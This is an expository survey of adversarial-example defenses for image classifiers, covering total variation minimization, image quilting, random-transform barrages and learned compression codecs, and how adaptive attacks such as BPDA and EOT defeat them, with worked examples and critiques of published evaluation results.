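TV(z) = |z₂ − z₁| + |z₃ − z₂| + … + |zₙ − zₙ₋₁|.

Guo and colleagues compute an image's total variation by adding up the ℓ2 norms of the differences between adjacent rows and between adjacent columns, separately for each color channel. Fine-grained noise greatly increases the total variation, while flat areas add nothing.

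The preprocessor first draws a random mask X. For each value xᵢ in the image, Xᵢ is 1 if the preprocessor keeps the value and 0 if it drops it, each with probability 1/2. It then finds the image z that minimizes

½ · Σᵢ Xᵢ · (zᵢ − xᵢ)² + λ · TV(z).

The first term penalizes any departure from the kept values. The dropped values don't appear in it, so only the second term determines what replaces them. The weight λ, which Guo and colleagues set to 0.03, controls the tradeoff between matching the kept values and smoothing the image.

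This formula follows their code package, released under the paper's title, *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*. The paper's printed formula doesn't square the first term, and it uses 1 − X as the mask, which would fit the dropped values instead of the kept ones. The code also measures total variation pixel by pixel, from each pixel's differences with its neighbors to the right and below, but for a single row this gives the same sum.

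Take a row of four pixels with the values 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.80, and suppose the mask drops the second. If the first three output pixels share a value a and the last has a larger value b, the objective is

½(a − 0.20)² + ½(a − 0.20)² + ½(b − 0.80)² + 0.03·(b − a).

Setting its derivatives to zero gives a = 0.215 and b = 0.77. The dropped pixel takes the value of its neighbors, and the edge shrinks from 0.60 to 0.555. Suppose an attacker can change each value by 0.04, or about 10 brightness steps.

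| Change to the first and third pixels | Values the solver receives | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20, –, 0.20, 0.80 | 0.215, 0.215, 0.215, 0.77 |
| +0.04 and −0.04 | 0.24, –, 0.16, 0.80 | 0.215, 0.215, 0.215, 0.77 |
| +0.04 and +0.04 | 0.24, –, 0.24, 0.80 | 0.255, 0.255, 0.255, 0.77 |

The preprocessor erases the alternating change completely but preserves the uniform change in full and even extends it to the dropped pixel. Guo and colleagues expected the method to work because adversarial perturbations tend to be small and localized. That describes attacks that ignore the preprocessor, but an attacker who accounts for it can shift whole regions, much as one can use coarse patterns against JPEG.

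### Differentiating the result of a solver

No formula gives z directly, so the released code passes the image to an iterative solver, which runs for up to 100 rounds. The solver is compiled code outside PyTorch, so PyTorch's automatic differentiation does not record its operations and cannot carry a gradient back to the input image. This differs from rounding, for which the software returns a gradient of zero.

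The output nevertheless has a useful derivative at most inputs. In the example,

a = (x₁ + x₃ + 0.03)/2

as long as the first three output pixels are equal. Raising x₁ slightly therefore raises all three of them by half as much, while changing the dropped value x₂ has no effect.

To find such derivatives for a whole image, an attacker could differentiate the equations that z satisfies at the minimum, which gives a system of linear equations for how z changes with x. The penalty complicates this because |t| has no derivative at t = 0 and the minimization makes many neighboring pixels exactly equal. The attacker would have to find these groups of equal pixels, treat each group as a single unknown, and differentiate the remaining problem. The resulting derivatives are valid only until a group splits or two groups merge. In the example, the first three pixels stay equal while x₃ − x₁ is between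 −0.09 and 0.03. Outside that range the slopes change, but the output remains continuous.

An attacker can also rewrite the solver in differentiable code and backpropagate through every iteration. However, Athalye and colleagues warn that differentiating through an optimization loop in a preprocessor often produces vanishing or exploding gradients.

### Replacing every patch

Image quilting was originally a technique for synthesizing textures. Guo and colleagues turned it into a preprocessor that works as follows:

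1. Before deployment, the defender cuts a million random patches of 5×5 pixels from ImageNet's training photographs and stores them in a bank.
2. The preprocessor divides the incoming image into overlapping patches of the same size. With the code's default overlap of two pixels, a 224×224 image gives 73 × 73 = 5,329 patches.
3. For each patch, it searches the bank for the K patches with the most similar pixel values and picks one of them at random. With K = 1, it always uses the nearest one.
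4. It pastes the chosen patches into a blank image. Where a new patch overlaps what is already there, a minimum graph cut finds the seam along which the two differ least, so that the joins are hard to see.

The incoming image affects the result only through the search in step 3, since even the seams depend only on patches from the bank. Guo and colleagues reasoned that the quilted image "only consists of pixels that were not modified by the adversary", and that a bank of real patches is unlikely to contain adversarial structures.

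The bank patches are codewords, as in rounding, except that each one is a list of 75 numbers (25 pixels with three colors each) instead of a single brightness. With K = 1, the cell of a codeword is the set of input patches that are closer to it than to any other codeword. A small change that keeps all 5,329 input patches in their cells leaves the quilted image the same, so the derivative is zero. When patches are drawn at random from the 10 nearest, small changes also leave the lists of candidates the same, so the average loss over all draws has a derivative of zero too. An attacker who only averages gradients over random draws (EOT) would therefore get a gradient of zero.

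### Choosing among clean patches

Suppose, for example, that patches have only two pixels and the bank contains (0.2, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2). The preprocessor replaces an input patch of (0.29, 0.2) with (0.2, 0.2). If the attacker raises the first pixel by 0.02, the input becomes (0.31, 0.2) and the preprocessor picks (0.4, 0.2) instead. The first output pixel changes by 0.2, ten times the attacker's change, and both outputs come entirely from clean data.

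The same calculation works for patches of any size. Let p be the input patch, c* the nearest patch in the bank, and c another patch. Adding a change δ to the input brings it closer to c than to c* if

2 · δ·(c − c*) > ‖p − c‖² − ‖p − c*‖².

The right side is small when the two patches fit the input almost equally well. With an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the left side can reach 2ε times the sum of the absolute differences between c and c*. The easiest patches to swap are therefore those that fit almost equally well but differ a lot. In the example, the condition is 2 · ε · 0.2 > 0.0121 − 0.0081, which holds for any ε above 0.01.

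An attacker who can switch 1% of the patches in an image between two candidates can choose from 2⁵³ quilted images. A larger patch bank would reproduce photographs more faithfully but would also contain more near-ties, the same conflict that Chen and colleagues identified in codebooks for single pixels.

### The original tests

Guo and colleagues measured the size of a perturbation by its normalized ℓ2 dissimilarity,

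‖x′ − x‖ / ‖x‖,

averaged over the images. Here x is the original image and x′ the attacked one. They used the one-step and iterative sign methods, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack, and reported top-1 accuracy, which counts only the network's first choice of label.

In the gray-box setting, the attacker knows the network and its weights but not that the defender transforms the images. An ordinary ResNet-50, with 76% accuracy on clean images, correctly classified 40–60% of adversarial images with random crops and 30–40% with total variation minimization or quilting. Quilting's accuracy hardly fell as the attacks grew stronger, but it was already low on clean images because the network had not been trained on quilted ones.

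The researchers therefore trained new networks on transformed images and first tested them in a black-box setting, where the attacker had only the original ResNet-50. The network trained on quilted images withstood 80–90% of the attacks, even at a dissimilarity close to 0.08. The best combination used a different architecture, Inception-v4, and averaged predictions over crops, total variation minimization and quilting. It kept about 71% accuracy at a dissimilarity of 0.06, compared with 75.1% without an attack.

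They then gave the attacker the weights of the retrained networks, but still not the transformation. The table shows accuracy at a dissimilarity of 0.06. The last column is for a network trained with ensemble adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples computed on several networks.

| Attack | Quilting, weights secret | Quilting, weights known | Total variation, weights known | Cropping, weights known | Ensemble adversarial training |
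|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.07% | 69.66% | 66.29% | 65.41% | 80.3% |
| One-step sign method | 65.45% | 39.55% | 31.37% | 49.52% | 69.15% |
| Iterative sign method | 65.59% | 33.22% | 40.99% | 43.89% | 5.07% |
| DeepFool | 65.20% | 34.54% | 44.69% | 44.92% | 1.84% |
| Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 | 64.11% | 30.51% | 48.41% | 41.06% | 22.23% |

The quilting columns show that clean patches do not keep an attack out. The network saw only patches from the bank, and the attacker computed the perturbations without any quilting, yet accuracy fell from about 70% to 30.5% under the Carlini–Wagner attack. The perturbations can only have lowered accuracy by changing which patches were chosen.

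Against total variation minimization, the crude one-step attack was more effective than the three iterative ones. The iterative attacks did not account for the smoothing, so they probably relied on fine changes that it removed.

Guo and colleagues concluded from the gray-box results that randomness is particularly important, because the two transformations without it, rounding and JPEG, were weak. But rounding and JPEG also differ from the other transformations in how they alter the image, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of randomness. Randomness also cannot explain the 80–90% figure for quilting, because that experiment used K = 1 and always took the nearest patch.

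The comparison with ensemble adversarial training is also uneven. Guo and colleagues describe their defenses as 18 to 24 times more robust against DeepFool, but DeepFool attacked the whole adversarially trained system and only part of theirs. They acknowledge that hiding the transformation gives their defenses an advantage.

The paper reports no tests with an attacker who knew the transformation. It argues that such an attack would be difficult and leaves attacks designed for these defenses to future work, but at one point it says that cropping, total variation minimization and quilting are fairly robust "in the white-box setting". The released code includes a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack that can crop the image and drop pixels at random during the search, but these options are off by default and the paper reports no results with them.

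### The adaptive attack

Athalye and colleagues reproduced the defenses with an Inception-v3 network. They cite the original result, in which the strongest defenses kept more than 60% top-1 accuracy at a dissimilarity of 0.01. They then ran white-box attacks, matching the method to each transformation.

| Transformation | Obstacle | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping and rescaling | Random | EOT |
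| Bit-depth reduction | Non-differentiable | BPDA with the identity as substitute |
| JPEG compression | Non-differentiable | BPDA with the identity as substitute |
| Total variation minimization | Both | EOT and BPDA |
| Image quilting | Both | EOT and BPDA |

Cropping and rescaling don't need BPDA because they only select and average pixels, which automatic differentiation handles correctly.

Athalye and colleagues report that they could bypass each transformation on its own. Against the strongest defense, their attack reduced accuracy to 0% and made the model assign the attacker's chosen wrong label to every image. They give no separate numbers for the other transformations and do not report an attack on the combination of crops, total variation minimization and quilting. For the combination, they cite He and colleagues' finding that combined defenses are usually not much stronger than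 their strongest member.

They don't specify the substitute for total variation minimization and quilting, but they cite these defenses as examples of preprocessors with g(x) ≈ x, for which the identity is the natural choice. The survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) mentions another option, a neural network that imitates the transformations and so provides a gradient.

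The swap condition for patches suggests why the identity can work for quilting. Suppose K = 1, and let v be the gradient of the base classifier's loss at the quilted patch c*. The straight-through attack adds a small multiple of v to the input. Since c* was the nearest patch, the right side of the condition cannot be negative, so this step can cause a swap to c only if v·(c − c*) is positive. If the loss is roughly linear between the two patches and the seams have little effect, every swap caused by the first step therefore raises the loss. The attacker cannot use the identity to predict when a swap will happen. The two patches may also be too far apart for the linear approximation to hold, which the attacker can only find out by running the real preprocessor at each step.

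Guo and colleagues argued that the graph cuts make quilting difficult to approximate with a differentiable function. BPDA avoids this difficulty because the attacker runs the real cuts instead of approximating them.

### A misplaced decimal

The size of the perturbation in this attack is unclear from the 2018 paper. The text gives a root-mean-square perturbation of 0.05 and a normalized dissimilarity of 0.01, while the table of results gives 0.005. The root-mean-square (RMS) perturbation of an image with N values is ‖x′ − x‖/√N. It is related to the dissimilarity by

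RMS perturbation = dissimilarity · ‖x‖/√N.

The last factor is the root-mean-square (RMS) brightness of the original image, which cannot exceed 1 if pixel values are between 0 and 1. A dissimilarity of 0.01 therefore allows an RMS perturbation of at most 0.01, so 0.05 is impossible. Dividing by the number of pixels instead of the number of color values raises the limit only to about 0.017. For an image with an RMS brightness of 0.5, a dissimilarity of 0.01 gives 0.005, as in the table. The 0.05 in the text is almost certainly a misprint.

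An RMS perturbation of 0.005 is about 1.3 brightness steps out of 256, while 0.05 would be about 13. At the same brightness of 0.5, a perturbation of 0.05 would mean a dissimilarity of 0.10, more than the largest perturbations that Guo and colleagues discuss. At 0.005, the successful attack's perturbation is one-sixth the size of those against which the defenses had kept 30–50% accuracy in the gray-box tests.

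### Keeping the quilting process secret

Athalye and colleagues report in a footnote that Guo and colleagues, in a reply, suggested the defense may be stronger if the attacker doesn't have complete information about the exact quilting process.

The published results only modestly support the value of keeping quilting secret, though the claim may well be true. The attackers in the gray-box tests knew nothing about quilting, and the Carlini–Wagner attack still reduced accuracy to 30.5%. When the attackers also lacked the network's weights, accuracy was 64.1%. Most of the protection in those tests therefore came from hiding the weights, and this finding applies only to attacks computed on an ordinary ResNet-50.

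It is also unclear how much of the process a defender could hide. Guo and colleagues published the patch size, the number of patches, their source, the code, and weights for networks trained on quilted images. A defender could still keep secret which million patches are in the bank, and change them from time to time. An attacker could then build several banks from the same public photographs and average gradients over them, treating the choice of bank as another source of randomness. Neither paper tested whether this attack would work against an unknown bank.

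The reply also fits poorly with the aims of the original paper, which criticized earlier defenses for violating Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should remain secure when the enemy knows how it works, and sought transformations that still work when the attacker has information about the defense. Athalye and colleagues accept that a defender may keep some things secret, but they think any convincing threat model should at least assume that the attacker knows the architecture and training algorithm and can submit images to the system. Attackers with that access may not need to know the patches, since Li and colleagues broke thermometer encoding using only the class scores the network returned.

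## Preprocessing designed to defeat the substitute gradient

The straight-through gradient is a sensible substitute as long as g(x) stays close to x. A defender can try to take that condition away. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*, proposed that a preprocessor should meet four conditions:

- The classifier gives ordinary images the same label with and without preprocessing, so f(g(x)) = f(x).
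- The output g(x) is far from x.
- The preprocessor is random and returns a different output each time it receives the same image.
- The preprocessor is non-differentiable.

The preprocessing is meant to change the input so much that the identity function is a poor substitute for it when the attacker computes gradients. It is also random, which is intended to keep the attacker from finding a better substitute, and non-differentiable, which is intended to stop expectation over transformation (EOT), an attack that needs gradients to average.

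None of these conditions requires the preprocessor to remove misclassified inputs. If f(g(x)) = f(x) also held for attacked images, the composite classifier would label every image as the base classifier does, and the defense would add no robustness. Real protection has to come from correcting the labels of attacked images, but the other three conditions concern only the attacker's gradient. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues proved a version of this conflict for random preprocessors in a simple two-class model. They showed that the random transformation adds less robustness as the classifier's labels depend less on it.

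### When the identity points the wrong way

The identity can be a poor substitute for a preprocessor whose output is far from its input, such as one that moves pixels. Suppose the preprocessor shifts a row of four pixels one place to the right, so that (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) becomes (0, x₁, x₂, x₃). Let the slopes of the base classifier's loss at the four output positions be 1, −1, 1 and −1. Since x₁ moves to the second position, its true slope is −1. The true slopes for x₂ and x₃ are 1 and −1, and x₄ has no effect. The straight-through gradient assigns 1, −1 and 1 to the first three pixels, so all three signs are wrong.

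A shift can produce an output far from x, but it has an ordinary derivative, so automatic differentiation computes the correct gradient without a substitute. Distance from x therefore defeats only an attack that uses the identity as its substitute. To stop an attacker who differentiates whatever can be differentiated, a single step would have to be both far from the identity and hard to differentiate.

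### Random distortion over a grid

The preprocessor that did best in the tests of Qiu and colleagues has two parts, a compression step and a random distortion. It works as follows:

1. Compress and decompress the image with Feature Distillation, a variant of JPEG whose quantization table suits a classifier better than a human viewer.
2. Pick one of the image's four corners at random as a starting point.
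3. Divide the image into cells, starting from that corner. Each cell has width d·(1 + u), where d is the normal cell size and u is a random number between −0.15 and 0.15. A separate draw sets the height.
4. Stretch or compress every cell to the normal size d × d. Compressed cells lose rows or columns of pixels, and anything pushed over the edge of the image disappears.
5. Crop or pad the result to the original size.

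Each cell begins where the last one ended, so the displacements add up. With 20-pixel cells, for example, a point fourteen cells from the starting corner typically moves by 6 or 7 pixels.

The whole preprocessor changes an image by 0.194 on the researchers' ℓ2 scale, compared with 0.034 for total variation minimization, and the classifier still labels 95% of the test images correctly. However, the distortion only moves, mixes and drops pixel values, so it is differentiable once the random numbers are fixed. The compression is the non-differentiable step, and it does not move objects in the image. Qiu and colleagues found that EOT defeats the distortion when it is used alone, and they acknowledge that an attacker can treat the two parts separately. Their goal for future work is a single function that meets all four conditions.

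### Tests by the designers

The tests used 100 ImageNet images that an Inception-v3 network classified correctly. The attacker knew everything except the random draws and tried to make the network output a randomly chosen wrong label. The attacker could change each image by a root-mean-square amount of at most 0.05. Qiu and colleagues took this limit from Athalye and colleagues, so they seem to have copied the misprint of 0.05 for 0.005, which would have made the test harder for their defense.

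| Attack | Accuracy | Attacker's label produced |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | – |
| BPDA, 231 rounds | 57% | 2% |
| BPDA with EOT, run up to the budget | 58% | 7% |
| EOT that ignores the compression, 50 rounds | 40% | 40% |
| EOT that ignores the compression, 10,000 rounds | 8% | 90% |

According to the paper's abstract, the strongest attacks succeed less than 7% of the time. That figure counts an attack as successful only if the network outputs the attacker's chosen label. Under BPDA with EOT, the network mislabeled 42 of the 100 images, compared with 5 without an attack.

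The last two rows contradict the claim more directly. This attack computes average gradients through the distortion and the classifier, ignoring the compression, then checks whether the resulting image also fools the complete system. Qiu and colleagues call it semi-brute-force and consider it impractical because 10,000 rounds took almost 20 hours. But it needed only 59 rounds to reach a 50% success rate and 207 to reach 70%. If all rounds take equally long, 59 rounds take about 7 minutes for the whole set of images.

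Compressing the image twice raised the number of rounds needed for a 70% success rate to more than 10,000. With three compressions, the attack did not reach 50% in that many rounds. These figures are weak evidence of robustness because the attack's search never accounts for the compression.

A more natural attack would use the straight-through gradient for the compression alone and differentiate the distortion exactly. The paper does not make clear whether its combination of BPDA and EOT did this or replaced the whole preprocessor with the identity. It attributes the attack's failure to g(x) being too far from x, which suggests that the whole preprocessor was replaced. All these results come from the defense's own designers.

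A later version by Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, *An Effective and Efficient Preprocessing-based Approach to Mitigate Advanced Adversarial Attacks*, merged distance and randomness into one condition, non-approximation, which says it should be difficult to find a differentiable function whose gradient is close to the gradient of g. But closeness to the true gradient doesn't determine whether a substitute is useful to an attacker. A quantizer's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so a constant function matches it but gives the attacker no direction to follow. The straight-through gradient often works even though it is wrong almost everywhere.

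### The Barrage of Random Transforms

In *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) tried to overwhelm the attacker with variety by combining many individually weak preprocessors into one. The barrage draws up to 10 of 25 transformations, such as JPEG compression, reduced color precision, noise, blurring, cropping and a whirlpool-like swirl, and applies them in random order with random settings. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the number of ordered sequences of k transformations out of n as n!/(n − k)!. For 10 out of 25, that is about 12 trillion, not counting the random settings.

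The designers used both BPDA and EOT to attack their own defense. For BPDA, they trained a small neural network to imitate each transformation, giving it the image, the coordinates of every pixel and the transformation's current random settings. For EOT, they averaged up to 40 gradients at each step. According to NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, a blog post about the project, the team could defeat each transformation every time when it was used alone. The combination was much harder to defeat, as these ImageNet results show. Top-5 accuracy counts a prediction as correct if the true label is among the network's five best guesses.

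| Network | Clean, top-1 | Clean, top-5 | Attacked, top-1 | Attacked, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76% | 93% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 78% | 94% | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50, 5 transformations | 65% | 85% | 16% | 51% |
| ResNet-50, 10 transformations | 65% | 85% | 36% | 57% |

The headline claim of a 24-fold improvement compares 36% with 1.5%. With 10 transformations, attacks that aimed for a particular label never succeeded.

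The team argued that this robustness was real because an attacker could follow the gradients. They found that the gradients neither vanished nor exploded as transformations were added, though their average length fell steadily from about 58 with none to 1.3 with ten. They also measured the cosine similarity between successive PGD steps, which is 1 in absolute value for steps along the same line and 0 for steps at right angles. Its average fell from 0.28 to 0.016. They concluded that PGD kept changing direction because no single perturbation works for so many transformations.

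A bad substitute would produce the same pattern, because the steps will also point in unrelated directions if the imitation networks return wrong derivatives. The shrinking length is also ambiguous, since an average of 40 conflicting gradients is short whatever causes the conflict. The checks rule out numerical failure, but they don't show whether adversarial examples are absent or the attack lacks the information to find them.

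### Exact derivatives against trained substitutes

Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, found a way to separate the two explanations. Many of the barrage's transformations are differentiable, so an attacker can compare the trained substitute with the exact gradient for those transformations. They rebuilt the defense because the original code and weights were not public. They trained a ResNet-50 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with 10 transformations per draw. They attacked 1,000 images with 40 steps of PGD and a budget of 16/255, changing only how the attack computed its gradients.

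| Gradient used by the attack | Nearly complete barrage | Differentiable transformations only |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.10% | 87.43% |
| Trained substitutes (BPDA) | 52.32% | 65.28% |
| Identity for every transformation | 36.49% | 41.25% |
| Exact where possible, trained substitutes elsewhere | 25.24% | – |
| Exact throughout | – | 26.06% |

The defense, the images and the budget are the same in every row of the last column, so trained substitutes alone account for 39 points of apparent robustness. The trained substitutes did worse than even the identity, which requires no training.

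Sitawarin and colleagues suggest several reasons. Each output pixel of the imitation network can depend only on input pixels within 11 places of it, but cropping and enlarging a 224×224 image can move pixels much further. Training may have stopped at a poor solution. During an attack, the networks receive images already altered by other transformations, but they were trained only on unaltered ones. The chain rule also multiplies the derivatives of all ten steps, so one bad substitute can spoil the whole gradient.

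The training error was also too large to guarantee useful gradients. Every network had a mean squared error below 0.01 per pixel, which allows a typical error of up to 0.1, or about 26 brightness steps, more than the attacker's budget of 16. A network can produce images that look like a transformation's output and still be wrong about how the transformation responds to a change as small as the attacker's.

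The experiment measured BPDA's failure only on transformations with a usable derivative, because only those allow a comparison with exact gradients. Sitawarin and colleagues conclude that BPDA is also unreliable on non-differentiable transformations. This is plausible, since the same kind of network imitates both, but the table includes no direct test of it. Their broader conclusion, that existing defenses of this type are probably not robust, is better supported, because the nearly complete barrage lost about half of its remaining accuracy when the attack used exact gradients wherever it could. How much further accuracy would fall without the remaining substitutes is unknown, so 25.24% is an upper bound on its accuracy under attack.

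### A stronger attack

Sitawarin and colleagues next tested how robust a barrage could be. They assembled 33 transformations and tuned the settings automatically for robustness. They also replaced the rounding in JPEG and color reduction with Shin and Song's cubic function, so every attack could use exact gradients. Accuracy on Imagenette was still 70.79% under ordinary EOT, because gradients from different random draws differed so much that their average was mostly noise.

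Their stronger attack reduces this noise in several ways. It averages the logits over the random draws, then maximizes the gap between the highest-scoring wrong class and the correct one. It uses the same sequence of transformations for all draws within a step, but with different settings. It also gives more weight to the part of the gradient that passes through the network's skip connections, which carry a signal around a group of layers. It combines the current gradient with several running averages of earlier ones.

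| Attack | Imagenette, ε = 16/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.04% | 81.12% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.46% | 61.13% |
| Ordinary EOT | 70.79% | 33.83% |
| Stronger attack | 6.34% | 29.91% |

A correct derivative was therefore not enough to reveal the weakness on Imagenette. Some robustness remained on CIFAR-10, but two adversarially trained networks without random transformations kept 45.30% and 46.89% accuracy under attack, with about the same clean accuracy.

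*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) gives a more favorable account of the barrage, listing it among the few defenses that have withstood attacks designed for them, with 29% robustness on CIFAR-10. That number probably comes from Sitawarin and colleagues. If so, it describes their tuned, differentiable version rather than the original.

### The barrage in 2025

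Guesmi and Shafique used the barrage as a baseline for their own defense, DRIFT, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. The clean accuracies below match their setting of five transformations.

| Network | No attack | PGD, barrage ignored | Adaptive PGD | Adaptive AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-v2 | 50.79% | 23.28% | 6.0% | 0% |
| Inception-v3 | 61.38% | 27.51% | 11.23% | 9.4% |
| DeiT-S | 74.07% | 28.57% | 5.2% | 3.1% |
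| ViT-B/16 | 68.78% | 31.22% | 7.31% | 4.67% |

These numbers broadly agree with the reassessment, but they come from the designers of a rival defense and, like the JPEG results, probably from a small test set. The AutoAttack column also conflicts with the finding of Sitawarin and colleagues that AutoAttack is weak against random transformations. The counting method might explain the difference. The ResNet-v2 mislabels about half of the images without any attack, so accuracy could approach 0% by chance if an image counts as lost after one wrong label in many tries.

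In the same study, a substitute gradient also weakened an attack on DRIFT. DRIFT consists of small differentiable filters, so an attack with EOT alone can use their exact derivatives. Under that attack, DRIFT kept between 48% and 57% accuracy across the four networks. When Guesmi and Shafique added BPDA with the identity as the substitute, it kept between 54% and 64%. Reporting only the combined attack, which sounds stronger, would have overstated DRIFT's robustness.

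### Checking the substitute

A failed BPDA attack may mean only that the attacker chose a bad substitute. A defender who wants to show otherwise can test the substitute separately. One method compares the slope that the gradient predicts in some direction v with the measured slope

[L(x + ηv) − L(x − ηv)] / (2η),

using the same random draws for both terms. The distance η matters. For the rounding example at x = 0.45, where the true gradient is zero, η = 0.01 gives a measured slope of zero, and the useless gradient passes the test. With η = 0.06, the attacker's full budget, the measured slope is about 2.8 and the gradient fails.

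The result of this check also depends on the direction tested. Guesmi and Shafique ran it on DRIFT with random directions and found median mismatches between 0.005 and 0.008, which they took as evidence of informative gradients. Their median gradient had a length of 1.67. In an image with 150,528 values, the typical slope of such a gradient in a random direction is only 1.67/√150,528, or about 0.004. The mismatch was as large as the slope they were measuring, and a gradient of all zeros would have scored about as well. A more demanding test would use the direction in which the attack would move the image.

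Defenders can also repeat the comparison of Sitawarin and colleagues by using their own substitute on transformations with known derivatives and measuring how much weaker the attack becomes. They should try several substitutes, including the identity, and report the lowest accuracy. Gradient-free attacks are another check, and one of them did better than BPDA against thermometer encoding. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) notes that the original barrage paper included no such attack. Randomness can make gradient-free attacks fail too, so their failure would not prove that a defense is robust.

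### The case for differentiable transformations

As a simpler solution, Sitawarin and colleagues recommend building random defenses only from differentiable transformations. An evaluator can then use exact gradients, so a failed attack can't be due to a bad substitute. The restriction made little difference to robustness in their experiments. The differentiable barrage kept 26.06% accuracy under the exact attack, about the same as the 25.24% that the nearly complete barrage kept under the best attack available.

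Usable gradients also make adversarial training possible. Training the tuned defense against 50 steps of the stronger attack raised its accuracy under attack from 29.91% to 41.30% on CIFAR-10, but only from 6.34% to 8.68% on Imagenette. The attack needs more than 1,000 steps to reach full strength, which is too much computation to repeat throughout training.

The recommendation matters most for defenses whose only evidence is that attacks have failed. A certificate like the one Chen and colleagues computed for rounded MNIST images does not depend on gradients.

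## Learned image compression

JPEG applies the same cosine patterns to every image. A learned codec uses neural networks fitted to photographs, and some of these networks invent plausible detail to replace what compression removed. Räber and colleagues argue in *Keep It Real* that these realistic codecs are much harder to attack than others, and that gradient masking does not explain the difference. They do not prove that the codecs are robust, so their case depends on how strong their attacks were.

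### How a learned codec works

An encoder network turns the image x into a list of numbers y, called the code. A quantizer rounds each number to an integer, which gives ŷ, and a decoder network turns ŷ into a new image x̂. An entropy model estimates how common each integer is, so that frequent values take fewer bits to store.

Training adjusts these networks to minimize

rate + λ·D − β·R.

The rate is the estimated number of bits. The distortion D is the average distance between the original and the reconstruction. The realism R is highest when the reconstructions, as a group, have the same statistics as natural photographs. The weights λ and β set the balance among these three terms.

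Suppose the code does not record the exact texture of a tree's leaves. A decoder that minimizes squared error outputs the average of all the textures that fit the code, which is a blur. A decoder with a large β generates leaves that look realistic but may match the original less closely pixel by pixel. The codec HiFiC learns to generate such detail by training against a second network. That network learns to distinguish reconstructions from real photographs, while the codec learns to produce reconstructions that the network classifies as real.

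The codes are much shorter than an uncompressed image, which takes 24 bits per pixel. In *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*, Räber, Plesner and colleagues (2025) measured 0.15 bits per pixel for HiFiC at its lowest setting and 0.14 for ELIC, a codec not trained for realism.

Räber and colleagues give two reasons why realism should help. Realistic reconstructions avoid blurs and other artifacts, which make an image unlike anything in the classifier's training data. Their invented details may also obscure the attacker's changes.

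However, realism in this sense does not depend on the original image, so a decoder that returned a random photograph every time would score perfectly. A realistic codec could also turn an attacked picture of a dog into a convincing picture of a cat, much as image quilting can mislead a classifier even though it builds the image only from clean patches.

### Gradients through the rounding step

As with JPEG, the rounding comes between two differentiable steps, here the encoder and the decoder, so the gradient through the whole codec is zero almost everywhere.

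Codec developers face this problem before any attacker does, because a zero gradient would stop the encoder from learning. *Three Gaps for Quantisation in Learned Image Compression* (2021) describes the usual solution, which is to add random noise to the code during training instead of rounding it. If a number in the code is 2.3, rounding gives 2 with a slope of 0. Adding noise between −0.5 and 0.5 gives a value between 1.8 and 2.8 with a slope of 1. *Adaptive Bitrate Quantization Scheme Without Codebook for Learned Image Compression* (2022) points out that the networks therefore never adjust to the real quantizer and only learn to tolerate errors.

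Räber and colleagues write that the learned codecs they tested support gradients "natively", which does not specify what replaces the rounding on the backward pass. Noise and the straight-through gradient would both give a slope of 1. Any useful gradient through these codecs must depend on such a substitute, so the attack the paper describes as using true gradients is a form of BPDA. The substitution affects only the quantizer, and the derivatives of both networks remain exact.

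### Codecs and attacks

The tests used ImageNet validation images and the same two classifiers as the JPEG tests, a ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Most attacks covered all 50,000 images.

Two of the codecs, CRDR and MRIC, have an adjustable realism setting, so one network can serve as both the low-realism and high-realism version. Räber and colleagues also paired HiFiC with Hyperprior, an older codec of similar design that was not trained for realism. ELIC has no realistic counterpart with public weights.

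They ran six attacks:

- **PGD without the codec** attacks the classifier alone.
- **White-box PGD** computes gradients through the codec and the classifier, for 10 steps.
- **The straight-through attack** replaces the whole codec with the identity on the backward pass, for 10 steps.
- **The U-Net attack** computes gradients through a U-Net that imitates the codec, for 100 steps.
- **The reconstruction attack** ignores the classifier and maximizes the squared difference between x and g(x), for 20 steps. It aims to distort the reconstruction so badly that the classifier fails.
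- **The borrowed-realism attack** takes gradients from the same codec at another realism setting. The researchers tried up to seven settings and kept the most damaging one.

The table shows the ResNet-50's accuracy in percent at a budget of 8/255. LR and HR stand for low and high realism.

| Codec | No attack | Reconstruction | PGD without codec | U-Net | Straight-through | White-box PGD | Borrowed realism |
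|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.73 | 78.67 | 27.16 | 0.02 | 3.18 | 78.72 | – |
| HiFiC | 61.53 | 55.37 | 56.84 | 7.98 | 32.19 | 6.65 | – |
| ELIC | 60.03 | 51.63 | 57.59 | 4.98 | 27.24 | 9.01 | – |
| CRDR, LR | 46.02 | 36.96 | 44.14 | 12.12 | 33.58 | 8.60 | 8.60 |
| CRDR, HR | 61.72 | 49.35 | 57.36 | 26.64 | 50.77 | 23.92 | 21.18 |
| MRIC, LR | 52.80 | – | 49.44 | – | – | 12.20 | 12.20 |
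| MRIC, HR | 63.06 | – | 57.38 | – | – | 21.98 | 21.10 |

The next table gives the lowest accuracy that any of these attacks reached. (In three cells it is slightly lower than in the paper's own summary, which leaves out the strongest attack there.)

| Classifier and codec | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Hyperprior | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-50, HiFiC | 11.83 | 6.65 | 1.80 |
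| ResNet-50, ELIC | 16.43 | 4.98 | 0.34 |
| ResNet-50, CRDR LR | 16.30 | 8.60 | 2.96 |
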